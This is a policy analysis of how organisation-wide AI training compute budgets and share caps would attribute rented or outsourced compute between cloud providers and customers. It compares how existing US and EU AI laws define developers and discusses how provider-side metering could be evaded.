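# Who is charged for rented and outsourced AI training compute under organisation-wide limits

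## Training budgets and the compute that developers rent

Developers of advanced AI train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and several recent proposals for slowing AI development would limit how much of this computing an organisation may do. One such limit, a *training budget*, caps the training compute that an organisation may use in a set period, counted across all its training runs. To apply it, a regulator has to know which organisation's training used each hour of chip time. This is simple for a company that trains its own models on its own machines. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, rent nearly all of their machines, so a limit also needs a rule on whether to charge the compute to the *provider* (which supplies the chips or the training as a service), the *customer* (which rents the chips or orders the training), or both.

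### Operations and chip-hours

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips do, usually measured by counting arithmetic steps. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Totals for large models run to around 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), a quantity called one *unit* here. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than one unit each, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

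Cloud companies sell compute by time, so they measure contracts in chip-hours, and converting those hours into operations requires knowing the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 is the common yardstick. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second on 8-bit numbers (one teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), which is at most about 7 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Real training runs well below the rated speed. At a quarter of it, one unit takes about 56 million H100-hours, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 H100s.

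Other chips convert into H100-equivalents by the ratio of rated speeds, so an hour on one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two-thirds of an H100-hour. Customers may also pay for hours in which the chips sit idle, which complicates any limit in FLOP. The hours on the invoice give an upper bound on the compute used for training, and a closer estimate requires records of how the chips were used.

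### Limits per model and limits per organisation

The more familiar kind of rule is a *per-run threshold*, which gives a developer extra duties once the compute used for a single model passes a set amount. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that such thresholds should serve as a filter because training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Models that pass the threshold should receive closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results can inform which precautions to require. A per-run threshold does not limit a developer's total compute. If the threshold is one unit, a developer can train twenty models just below it without taking on any extra duties. Under a training budget of 10 units a year, the same developer would have to stop at about the tenth model.

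Final training runs also account for a fairly small part of a large developer's chip use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. At a quarter of rated speed, a fleet of that size completes one unit in two days. Much of the rest of the year goes to serving customers, and much goes to research. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it found the same pattern at other developers.

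Those experiments are the main reason some people prefer to limit the whole organisation. If a government delays only the big training runs, researchers can go on improving algorithms, and the unused improvements pile up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". He expects it to produce sudden bursts of progress when the regulator approves a run, and he points out that others could steal the improvements before then. A limit on all R&D compute slows the improvements. Lifland rates his confidence in these arguments as medium. They most strongly support limits that include experiments, because a budget that covered only finished models' training runs would close the twenty-models loophole without reducing the overhang.

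Limits on organisations have drawbacks too. They are blunt, since a hundred small weather-forecasting models can use up a budget as fast as one large general-purpose model. They also need more bookkeeping than per-run thresholds. A regulator can tell whether a model has passed a per-run threshold without settling whose compute was used, because the total is the same whoever owned the chips (though someone must still bear the duties that follow). To check an organisation's total against its budget, the regulator must first attribute each chip-hour to an organisation.

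The 2026 proposal closest to a training budget is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*. It recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company puts into internal R&D, a progressive tax on amounts below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop against evasion. An R&D cap is broader than a training budget because it counts experiments that never lead to a finished model, but it raises the same problem of deciding whose compute it was.

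### The 2026 proposals to limit shares

Two better-known proposals limit how a company divides its compute. One is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, published in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in favour of tools to "pace" the frontier, and the paper sets out four options for doing so in the United States. The option that deals with compute would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it carries out in the open. That would leave about 5% for improving capabilities, including training.

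Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it divided its compute. The company would publish the results of everything it ran on the safety share, and most of the code, so the auditors would not have to judge which research is really about safety. The group thinks a regulator would struggle to make that judgment. A company that slipped capabilities work into the safety share would pay for all of it, while its competitors would get the benefit. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. In its projections, the group still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It presented the whole proposal as tentative, after less than a week of drafting.

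Current practice is far from those figures. Anthropic began publishing measurements of its own compute use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in one week of July. The proposed 25% is a share of all compute, including customers' use, so the gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

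The second proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), starts with published accounts of compute use. A company would log every workload on its chips in GPU-hours (hours of use of one graphics processor, the most common type of AI chip) and record who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. It would convert the hours to H100-equivalents, separate the workloads that improve capabilities from those that do not, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify it. In the paper's example of an unrestricted company, capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute. In its example with pacing, capabilities R&D takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Reposting the proposal a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI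 rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. They said they were not very confident in any one detail.

These limits are percentages, as elifland and romeo (2026) make explicit for the Dean and Larsen cap in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A company that doubles its fleet can therefore double its capabilities work and stay within the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, growth would offset a cut from 66% of compute to 15%, a factor of 4.4, in about thirteen months. A training budget in FLOP does not grow with the fleet, but a percentage spares the government from deciding how much training is too much and avoids giving a start-up and a giant the same allowance.

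Both kinds of limit require a decision about which compute counts as the company's. Economic analysis of the share proposals can take this as given. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and works out whether customers or capability research can supply extra safety compute more cheaply. In practice, most of the compute that a lab like Anthropic divides among these uses belongs to other companies.

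### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of the compute that five leading developers had at their disposal at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, such as Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
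| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI itself, now part of SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia had been selling. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, gives 1.64 million chips. All the figures are now well out of date as a guide to size. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

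Ownership has changed less. According to Epoch AI's documentation, cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, filed in October 2026, showed at least $475 billion in commitments to buy cloud compute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Epoch AI counts compute by use here, and tracks chip ownership in a separate data set, because ownership is a poor guide to what a developer can do. Counted by ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no compute, and Google would look far larger than its AI lab is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's holdings at roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about half served its cloud business. Some of that half went to Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google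 DeepMind. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from another competitor, SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

These estimates count a chip as used by Anthropic if Anthropic has it available, even while it sits idle, and they don't distinguish between training a model and serving one. A training budget would have to exclude idle time and count training separately from serving.

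Epoch AI also finds it hard to place the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to sell access through their own services. Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, books all the revenue, and gives the cloud company a cut. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from sales through Microsoft and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts, so Anthropic's total includes this compute and OpenAI's probably does not. The choice changes the estimates by around 10–25%. This convention seems reasonable for statistics, but it would be a weakness in a legal limit, because two companies could change the count by rewriting a contract without changing what the chips do. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 100 units of compute could use 15 for capabilities; if it could also count 25 units that a cloud company runs on its behalf,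 it could use 18.75.

### Five roles in one chip-hour

Those sales are hard to attribute to one company because the chips may be paid for by one company, controlled by another and earning money for a third. Training involves even more roles that can be separated. For any chip-hour of training, someone owns the chip, someone pays, and someone runs the job, which includes starting it, watching it and being able to stop it. Someone also decides that the training will happen, and on what model and data, and someone keeps the model at the end, which means they hold its weights (the numbers that training produces) and can use it or sell it.

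When Google trains a model on its own chips, all five roles stay inside one corporate group. When xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from the cloud company Oracle, Oracle owned the chips and xAI presumably held the other four roles. Most people have this ordinary kind of rental in mind when they speak of a lab's compute. But a customer with no machine-learning staff can have the provider's engineers run the job, an investor can pay the bill, and a developer can move part of the work to an outside company.

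Each of the five roles is a plausible basis for a charge, for a different reason. Owners of big data centres are few and easy to find. Whoever runs the job knows what it is. Whoever decided to run it could have chosen not to. Whoever keeps the model has the capability that the limit was meant to slow. Whoever pays can be identified from financial records, though paying is probably the easiest of the five roles to shift to another party.

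Suppose that a law gives every organisation a training budget of 10 units a year. Provider P owns a fleet that does 40 units of work in the year. That is equivalent to about 256,000 H100s running nonstop at a quarter of their rated speed, a little less than Colossus 1. P spends 6 units on training its own models and 4 on serving its own users. The remaining 30 go to training models for customers. Lab A rents 18 of them directly from P. Lab B rents 8 through R, a reseller that rents the chips from P. The last 4 go to a model that P's engineers train to order for Company C, which has no AI engineers.

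| Work on P's chips | Units | Runs the job | Pays | Decides to train | Keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's own models | 6 | P | P | P | P |
| Serving P's users | 4 | P | P | no training | no training |
| Lab A's models | 18 | Lab A | Lab A | Lab A | Lab A |
| Lab B's models | 8 | Lab B | Lab B pays R, and R pays P | Lab B | Lab B |
| Company C's model | 4 | P | Company C | Company C | Company C |

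In this example, the five companies are also independent of one another, none of them trains anywhere else, and R trains nothing itself. The 4 units that serve P's users are used for inference, so they fall outside a training budget. The 6 that train P's own models are charged to P under any interpretation. The other 30 run on chips that P owns, but customers keep the resulting models. Until the law is clear on whether owning the chips or keeping the model determines who is charged, nobody can tell which of these companies has broken the limit.

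## What AI laws and bills say about training done for someone else

The AI laws now in force in the European Union and in American states put duties on developers, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, but do not cap how much training an organisation may do. They use training compute to pick out the models that need attention. To assign these duties, each law has to define "developer", and anyone who drafts a training budget will probably start from one of those definitions. Company C's model, which P's engineers trained to order with 4 units of compute, is a good test of the definitions.

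California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In California, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit compute on 7 December 2026, at the start of the state's new legislative session (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

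| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Duties on whoever puts a model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Much like SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July 2026, with a later revision by Rep. Lori Trahan | Safety plans, audits and outside assessments |
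| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | Government testing, with power to limit what goes into development |
| California SB 27 | Becker's bill, awaiting its first hearings | A cap on the share of compute for AI research and development |

### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Rep. Jay Obernolte in July, defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than one unit of compute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) uses the same phrase. Neither text defines "initiated".

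The word may be there only to cover training runs that have started but not finished. SB 53 supports this reading, because its definition also includes a developer that "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so the drafters evidently had unfinished models in mind. If so, P is the developer of Company C's model because P trained it, and C is not a developer.

But "initiated" can also mean causing the training to happen, in the way that a company's board initiates an inquiry that outside lawyers carry out. On this reading, C is a developer because it initiated the training when it placed the order, and P is also a developer because it trained the model.

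P could also argue that C trained the model in the same sense that a company "built" its headquarters when it hired a builder, and that P merely sold a service. That would make C the only developer. This seems the weakest of the interpretations, because P's engineers did train the model by any ordinary description.

The drafters probably had unfinished runs in mind, but the words fit a customer's order just as well. For the laws' current purpose, this overlap does little harm, because at worst two companies publish safety plans for one model. Under a training budget, the ambiguity could determine whether a company may keep training. P has already used 6 of its 10 units on its own models. If the law also charges P for C's model, P has reached its limit and must stop training until the next period. If the law charges only C, P has 4 units left.

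Ordinary rental is easier to classify because Lab A's staff run their own jobs on P's chips. Under any interpretation, Lab A has trained its models and P has only supplied machines. SB 53 also requires that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the compute, which fits Lab A. A budget that borrowed this language would therefore work as a customer rule for rented chips. For managed training, where the provider's engineers do the work, it could be a provider rule or a joint rule, depending on how a court interpreted the verb "train".

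Companies that only rent out chips fall outside these definitions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, put most of its duties on developers but some on operators of large computing clusters. An operator would have had to identify any customer that used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down that customer's training. The bill did not treat the operator as the developer of the customer's model.

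How many custom-made models these definitions cover depends on the threshold. Few companies without AI staff are likely to order a model of one unit or more. AB 1, another California bill from 7 December, would revise SB 53 and lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of a unit (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Disputes over who "initiated" a training run would presumably become more common at that level.

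### Adding up spending over 36 months

Most of the duties in the July FRONTIER Act fall only on larger developers. The bill measures size on the first day of each month, using the combined revenue and AI development costs of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A developer counts as large if the group took in more than $50 million in revenue and incurred at least $1 billion in AI development costs. If revenue passes $5 billion and those costs pass $10 billion, the developer counts as very large, and a licensed outside organisation must assess its safety practices.

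This is the closest any of these texts comes to the account that a training budget would need. It covers a whole organisation over a set period, and it includes every model, even failed ones, because it counts spending on AI "development" as well as on training. SB 53 measures size by revenue alone, with a threshold of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, again including affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, but that was a lifetime total, which could only rise. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that replaced this test with a revenue test like SB 53's.

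The monthly calculation is worth copying. Under a limit of 10 units per calendar year, a developer could use 10 units in December and another 10 in January, putting 20 units into a single model in two months. A regulator that each month checked the total for the previous twelve months would catch this. The length of the period also matters. A limit of 30 units per 36 months would let a developer use all 30 in the first month, while a limit of less than one unit per month would rule out large runs, which use a lot of compute in a few weeks.

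The spending test is much less useful for deciding whose training it was, because it can count the same job twice. The bill covers amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning and some related work. ("Incurred" covers costs that a company owes but has not yet paid.) Company C's 4 units come to about 224 million H100-hours. Suppose that P charges C $2 per H100-hour, or about $450 million, and that the job costs P $300 million in power, staff and equipment. P's costs count as well as C's payment, because the definition does not require the spending to be on the spender's own models. If both companies are frontier developers, the job adds $450 million to C's total and $300 million to P's.

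The double count makes sense in a size test. The test compares each company's total with a fixed threshold to find companies with large AI operations, which P and C both have. Neither company uses up anything that the other might need. If a training budget used the same definition with FLOP in place of dollars, it would charge the full 4 units to P and to C. This is the joint rule, which a legislature might adopt without having discussed it.

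Ordinary chip rental raises the same problem. If Lab A rents chips from P, its rent is clearly spending on AI training. P's spending on the chips may count too, if a regulator accepts that a company can incur costs attributable to somebody else's training. For Google or Amazon, which rent out chips and also develop models, whether this spending counts would hardly affect the result of the size test, because they spend so much on AI anyway. Under a training budget, it would determine whether their cloud businesses used up their own AI teams' allowance.

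Money is also a poor measure of when the training happened. The FRONTIER Act counts spending whether or not a company's accountants spread the cost over several years. If P buys $10 billion of chips and the purchase qualifies as AI development spending, the whole amount enters P's total at once and drops out after 36 months, even if the chips are still running. A developer that rents the same chips adds the cost month by month. A cheap contract could also make a developer look smaller than it is, so the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act valued compute at average published cloud prices. A budget in FLOP avoids both problems because it counts the computation itself in the month it is done.

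### Affiliates

A company could easily escape a limit on organisations if each of its subsidiaries had its own allowance. Ten subsidiaries with 10 units each would have 100 units between them. The size tests therefore include a company's *affiliates*. SB 53 uses the standard definition of an affiliate as a person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

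The July FRONTIER Act covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is under the other's control through that intermediary, or shares a controlling owner with it in the same way. Read literally, this leaves out the simplest case, a parent company that owns a subsidiary directly. The omission is almost certainly a drafting error, and a court might well disregard it. It would rarely change the result of a size test, but if a training budget used the same wording, the gap would be worth a great deal of money to any company that set up a direct subsidiary to train its next model.

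Neither text defines "control". Lawyers usually take it to mean a majority of the votes or some other power to direct the company, so it is unclear whether a large minority shareholding counts.

An organisation-wide budget would also need a rule for training that a company did before it was acquired. Suppose P has used 6 units this year and buys a lab that has used 9. If the lab's past training counts, the group has used 15 units and is over the limit on the day the purchase closes. If it does not count, P gains a set of freshly trained models without using any of its budget. The FRONTIER Act adds up what a developer and its affiliates spent "collectively" over the previous 36 months, but does not specify whether they must have been affiliates throughout. Including the acquired company's history seems the safer choice, perhaps with extra time for the combined group to get back under its limit.

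Under these texts, affiliates count towards a company's size, but the compute threshold applies to one model at a time, and none of the texts adds up affiliates' compute.

### Models that change hands

The EU AI Act deals most directly with models made to order. It places responsibility on the "provider", which here means the company that brings a model to market, not the one that supplies the chips. The definition covers a company that develops a general-purpose model or has one developed, provided that it places the model on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when one actor has another develop a model and then places it on the market, the actor that ordered the model is responsible. This is almost exactly the case of C and P, so under EU law C is responsible for the model and P is not.

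Under the guidelines, a company also cannot keep a model's compute total down by giving the last stages of training to a contractor. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once the total compute used to train it passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of a unit. That total includes the initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model produces). Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and any later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" belongs to the same model.

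This comes close to a customer rule, but it depends on a finished model being sold or released. If C uses its model only inside the company, it may never place the model on the market, and so may have no duties as a provider under the act. That is defensible in a law about products, but a training budget has to charge compute at the time of training, whether or not the model is later released.

The New York legislature's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act treated the company that trained a model as its developer, but allowed that role to pass to a buyer. If the developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the buyer became the developer from then on. P would therefore have been responsible for Company C's model at first, and C would have become responsible on delivery. If P had kept a licence to reuse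 the model, P would have remained responsible.

This makes sense for safety duties, since the company that holds the model is the one that can secure it and respond to incidents. But the same clause would seriously weaken a training budget. P could use its 10 units on a model, sell all the rights to a company that has never trained anything, and get its 10 units back, then do the same with each new buyer. To prevent this, a budget would have to keep the compute charged to whoever was charged during training, even after the model and its safety duties had moved to someone else.

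Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under two American texts, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act, a model's training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant change that a developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose Company D downloads a free model that took 0.98 units to train and adds 0.05 units. The total is 1.03 units, which is above the one-unit threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, D looks like a frontier developer, even though it did about 5% of the training. Under SB 53, D has a good defence against being classed as one, because it has not itself used a full unit.

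Companies that divide a training job can also use that defence. If P does the first 0.8 units of training and C does another 0.8 on its own machines, the model has been trained with 1.6 units of compute, yet on a strict reading of SB 53 neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer. California's attorney general could reply that the statute counts the original run towards the total, whoever carried it out.

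The Commission's guidelines avoid most such disputes by treating a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. D's 0.05 units are far below a third of the original's 0.98, so D takes on no duties as a model provider. If a company cannot find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

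Neither cumulative counting nor the one-third rule would work unchanged in a budget. If 1,000 companies fine-tuned D's free model, cumulative counting would charge them 980 units in total for an original run that took 0.98. The one-third rule would charge too little. With an original model of 9 units, a company could add almost 3 units of training without any charge, nearly a third of its annual allowance in the example. A budget should charge each company only for the compute it adds, however much compute went into the earlier training. A per-run threshold still needs the cumulative figure, because the final model's capability depends on all of the training.

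### The bills that would limit compute

Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft would grant the broadest power over AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to require companies to set and keep to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to limit. The phrase ties compute to the model being developed rather than to the owner of the machines, so chips that Lab A rents would naturally count towards Lab A's bound. For Company C's model, the regulator would still have to decide whether the developer was C or P. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time to write a rule on this.

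A rule for deciding whose annual total a model's training counts towards matters less under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. Reviewers can examine a model without knowing whose total includes its training. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. They say it relies on independent organisations to verify developers' safety practices, as MONITOR does. Neither bill, as they describe it, limits an organisation's compute.

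California's SB 27 does include a cap on compute. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, describes proportional limits on compute for AI research and development, minimum spending on safety, and a delay before developers can use new models for such research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap more narrowly, as a limit on the share of compute that goes to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

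Like the proposals from AI Futures Project and from Dean and Larsen, this bill would limit the share of a developer's compute used for research, so the state would have to establish the developer's total compute as well as the part used for research. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Neither Data Governance Signal nor White mentions whether rented machines count. The bill would make little sense if they did not count, because OpenAI and Anthropic would then have almost nothing to report.

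Counting by use solves the problem for companies that only rent out chips. It is harder to apply to a company like P, which trains its own models and also rents chips to other developers. P's fleet does 40 units of work, 30 of which are training for customers. The share of the fleet's work that counts as P's research and development depends on how the state treats those 30 units.

| Treatment of the 30 units | P's research and development | P's total compute | Share |
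|---|---|---|---|
| Part of P's total, as service to customers | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Not P's compute at all | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Part of P's total, as research and development | 36 | 40 | 90% |

Under a 15% cap, P would be exactly at the limit, at four times the limit or at six times the limit, depending on how its computing is counted, even though its chips would be doing the same work in each case. Treating the rented chips as service to customers would also let P expand its own research by renting more capacity to competitors. If P added 20 units and rented all of them to other labs for training, its total would rise to 60 units, and the limit on its own training would rise from 6 units to 9.

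## Charging the provider

Charging whoever owns the chips is the quickest way to settle who has broken the limit. Under this *provider rule*, all training on P's machines counts towards P's budget, regardless of who ordered it or who keeps the model. P's own 6 units and its customers' 30 total 36, which puts P 26 units over the limit of 10. Lab A, Lab B and Company C are charged nothing.

To comply, P would have to meter its chips, tell training apart from other work, keep a running total across all its customers, and stop selling training time once the total reached 10 units. The total would have to include training by P's own staff, or P could avoid the limit by calling its customers' work internal.

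P would probably write a training allowance into each contract and charge extra for it, rather than wait until the budget ran out and cut customers off in the middle of a run. An hour of training would then cost more than an hour of inference on the same chip, and the scarce allowance would go to whoever paid most.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what cloud companies know about their customers' work. It recommends that cloud companies keep records, check what AI developers report to the government, and cut off developers who break the rules, much as banks do with suspicious clients. It doesn't propose a budget for providers, but such a budget would need almost the same checks, and most of the data for them already exists.

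Billing records are the simplest source of data on a customer's compute use. They show which chips the customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify. The provider estimates the operations performed by multiplying the chips' rated speed by the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate.

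That estimate depends heavily on how many H100-hours one unit is assumed to take. Heim and colleagues calculate that a unit takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 130 million H100-hours. The running example assumes that chips run at a quarter of their rated speed, which gives 56 million. Using Heim and colleagues' figure, P's fleet would do about 17 units of work a year instead of 40, and the training on it would come to roughly 16 units instead of 36. P would be over the limit either way, but a smaller provider might be over it under only one of the figures, so the regulator would have to prescribe how H100-hours are converted to units.

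Direct measurements are better. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and providers can also measure memory use, traffic between machines and electricity. Electricity alone is a rough guide, because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even when a customer rents whole machines and controls all the software on them, the provider runs the network and so can measure traffic.

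These measurements also help to distinguish training from inference. In 2024, a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns among them and little traffic to the internet, whereas a model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues learned that companies often already collect this kind of information to make their services run better.

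They suggest that a provider combine the methods by identifying the customer, asking what the chips are for, comparing the answer with the measurements, and investigating doubtful cases. None of this requires reading the customer's code or data. The provider would not learn which data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, but a training budget doesn't depend on either.

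### Where the metering fails

Heim and colleagues designed these checks to find very large jobs, and they recommend ignoring the vast majority of what runs in a data centre. A training budget covers all of an organisation's runs, so a provider would also have to classify thousands of smaller ones. Small experiments lack the scale that is the most obvious sign of frontier training.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because the model spends much of its time generating answers, and this chip activity looks a lot like serving customers. A lack of traffic to outside users is still a sign of training, but a company running AI agents for its own staff would also produce little outside traffic.

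Automatic classifiers reached 95% accuracy at telling ten kinds of AI model apart on a public research data set of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied than those used in research, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to the government. For a budget, the concern is how much compute the misclassified jobs used. If P mislabelled 5% of its fleet's work as inference, it would miss 2 units, a fifth of its annual allowance.

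A regulator could avoid much of this by treating all time on AI chips as training unless the customer shows otherwise. The billing records would then be nearly enough, but companies that only serve models would have to prove that they weren't training. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

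Customers may also disguise their work by using unusual number formats, creating misleading network traffic or choosing less efficient algorithms, all of which waste computing time. Heim and colleagues think this waste could make many disguises too expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. But it is a weaker deterrent under a hard limit than under the reporting duties they had in mind. A developer will not waste much compute to avoid filing a report, but it might accept a large loss to avoid having to stop training.

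The provider's own incentives seem a more serious problem. If only customers were charged, an independent cloud company would have little reason to undercount their training. Under a provider rule, P can sell another unit of training for each one it records as inference. The customer also gains, because it gets the training it wanted. Heim and colleagues worry about collusion where a developer owns its data centres or has close financial ties to its provider, and a provider rule would create the same incentive to collude in every rental.

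They suggest outside scrutiny for such cases, including inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. They also mention a registry of advanced chips, which would be especially useful here. An inspector who knew how many chips P owned could work out that the fleet can do about 40 units a year, and ask P to account for all of them. P could still mislabel some of the work, but it could not hide a large part of the fleet.

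### Eighteen units from three providers

Suppose the metering works and P complies. P keeps 6 units for its own models, which leaves 4 to sell. Lab A wants 18 units, so it buys those 4 from P and 7 each from Q and S, two independent cloud companies that train no models of their own.

| Company | Training on its chips | Lab A's part of that | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 7 |
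| S | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lab A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lab A completes all 18 units, nearly twice what the law allows an organisation in a year, without anyone breaking the rules. None of it counts towards Lab A's budget, and Q and S each have 3 units left over.

Large developers can already work this way. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has spent years building software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic built the software to keep costs down and depend less on any one supplier. Under a provider rule, it would also help Anthropic find unused training allowance.

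Heim and colleagues consider developers who split their work among providers, which they compare to splitting a bank transfer to avoid having it reported. They think this would be hard with frontier models. The next generation will need about ten times as much compute as the largest existing models, so if the government sets a per-run threshold just above those models, a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers to keep each part below it. Few companies could supply that much compute, and the split would probably be detected.

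This argument doesn't apply to a provider's training budget. Lab A needs only three providers, not ten, and has nothing to hide from them. If it is training several models, it can train each at a different provider without splitting a run. It could also train a single 18-unit model by moving the partly trained model from one provider to the next, though this would take extra time and engineering. Providers could pool their records to work out Lab A's total, but this rule sets no limit on that total.

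The provider rule limits the total supply of training compute. Twelve providers with 10 units each can host at most 120 units of training a year. That could slow the industry if the providers' fleets would otherwise have done much more, but it does not stop one developer from buying most of the supply. In the example, the rule may not slow the industry, because four providers have a combined allowance of 40 units, which is enough for all 36 units that P hosted before the limit.

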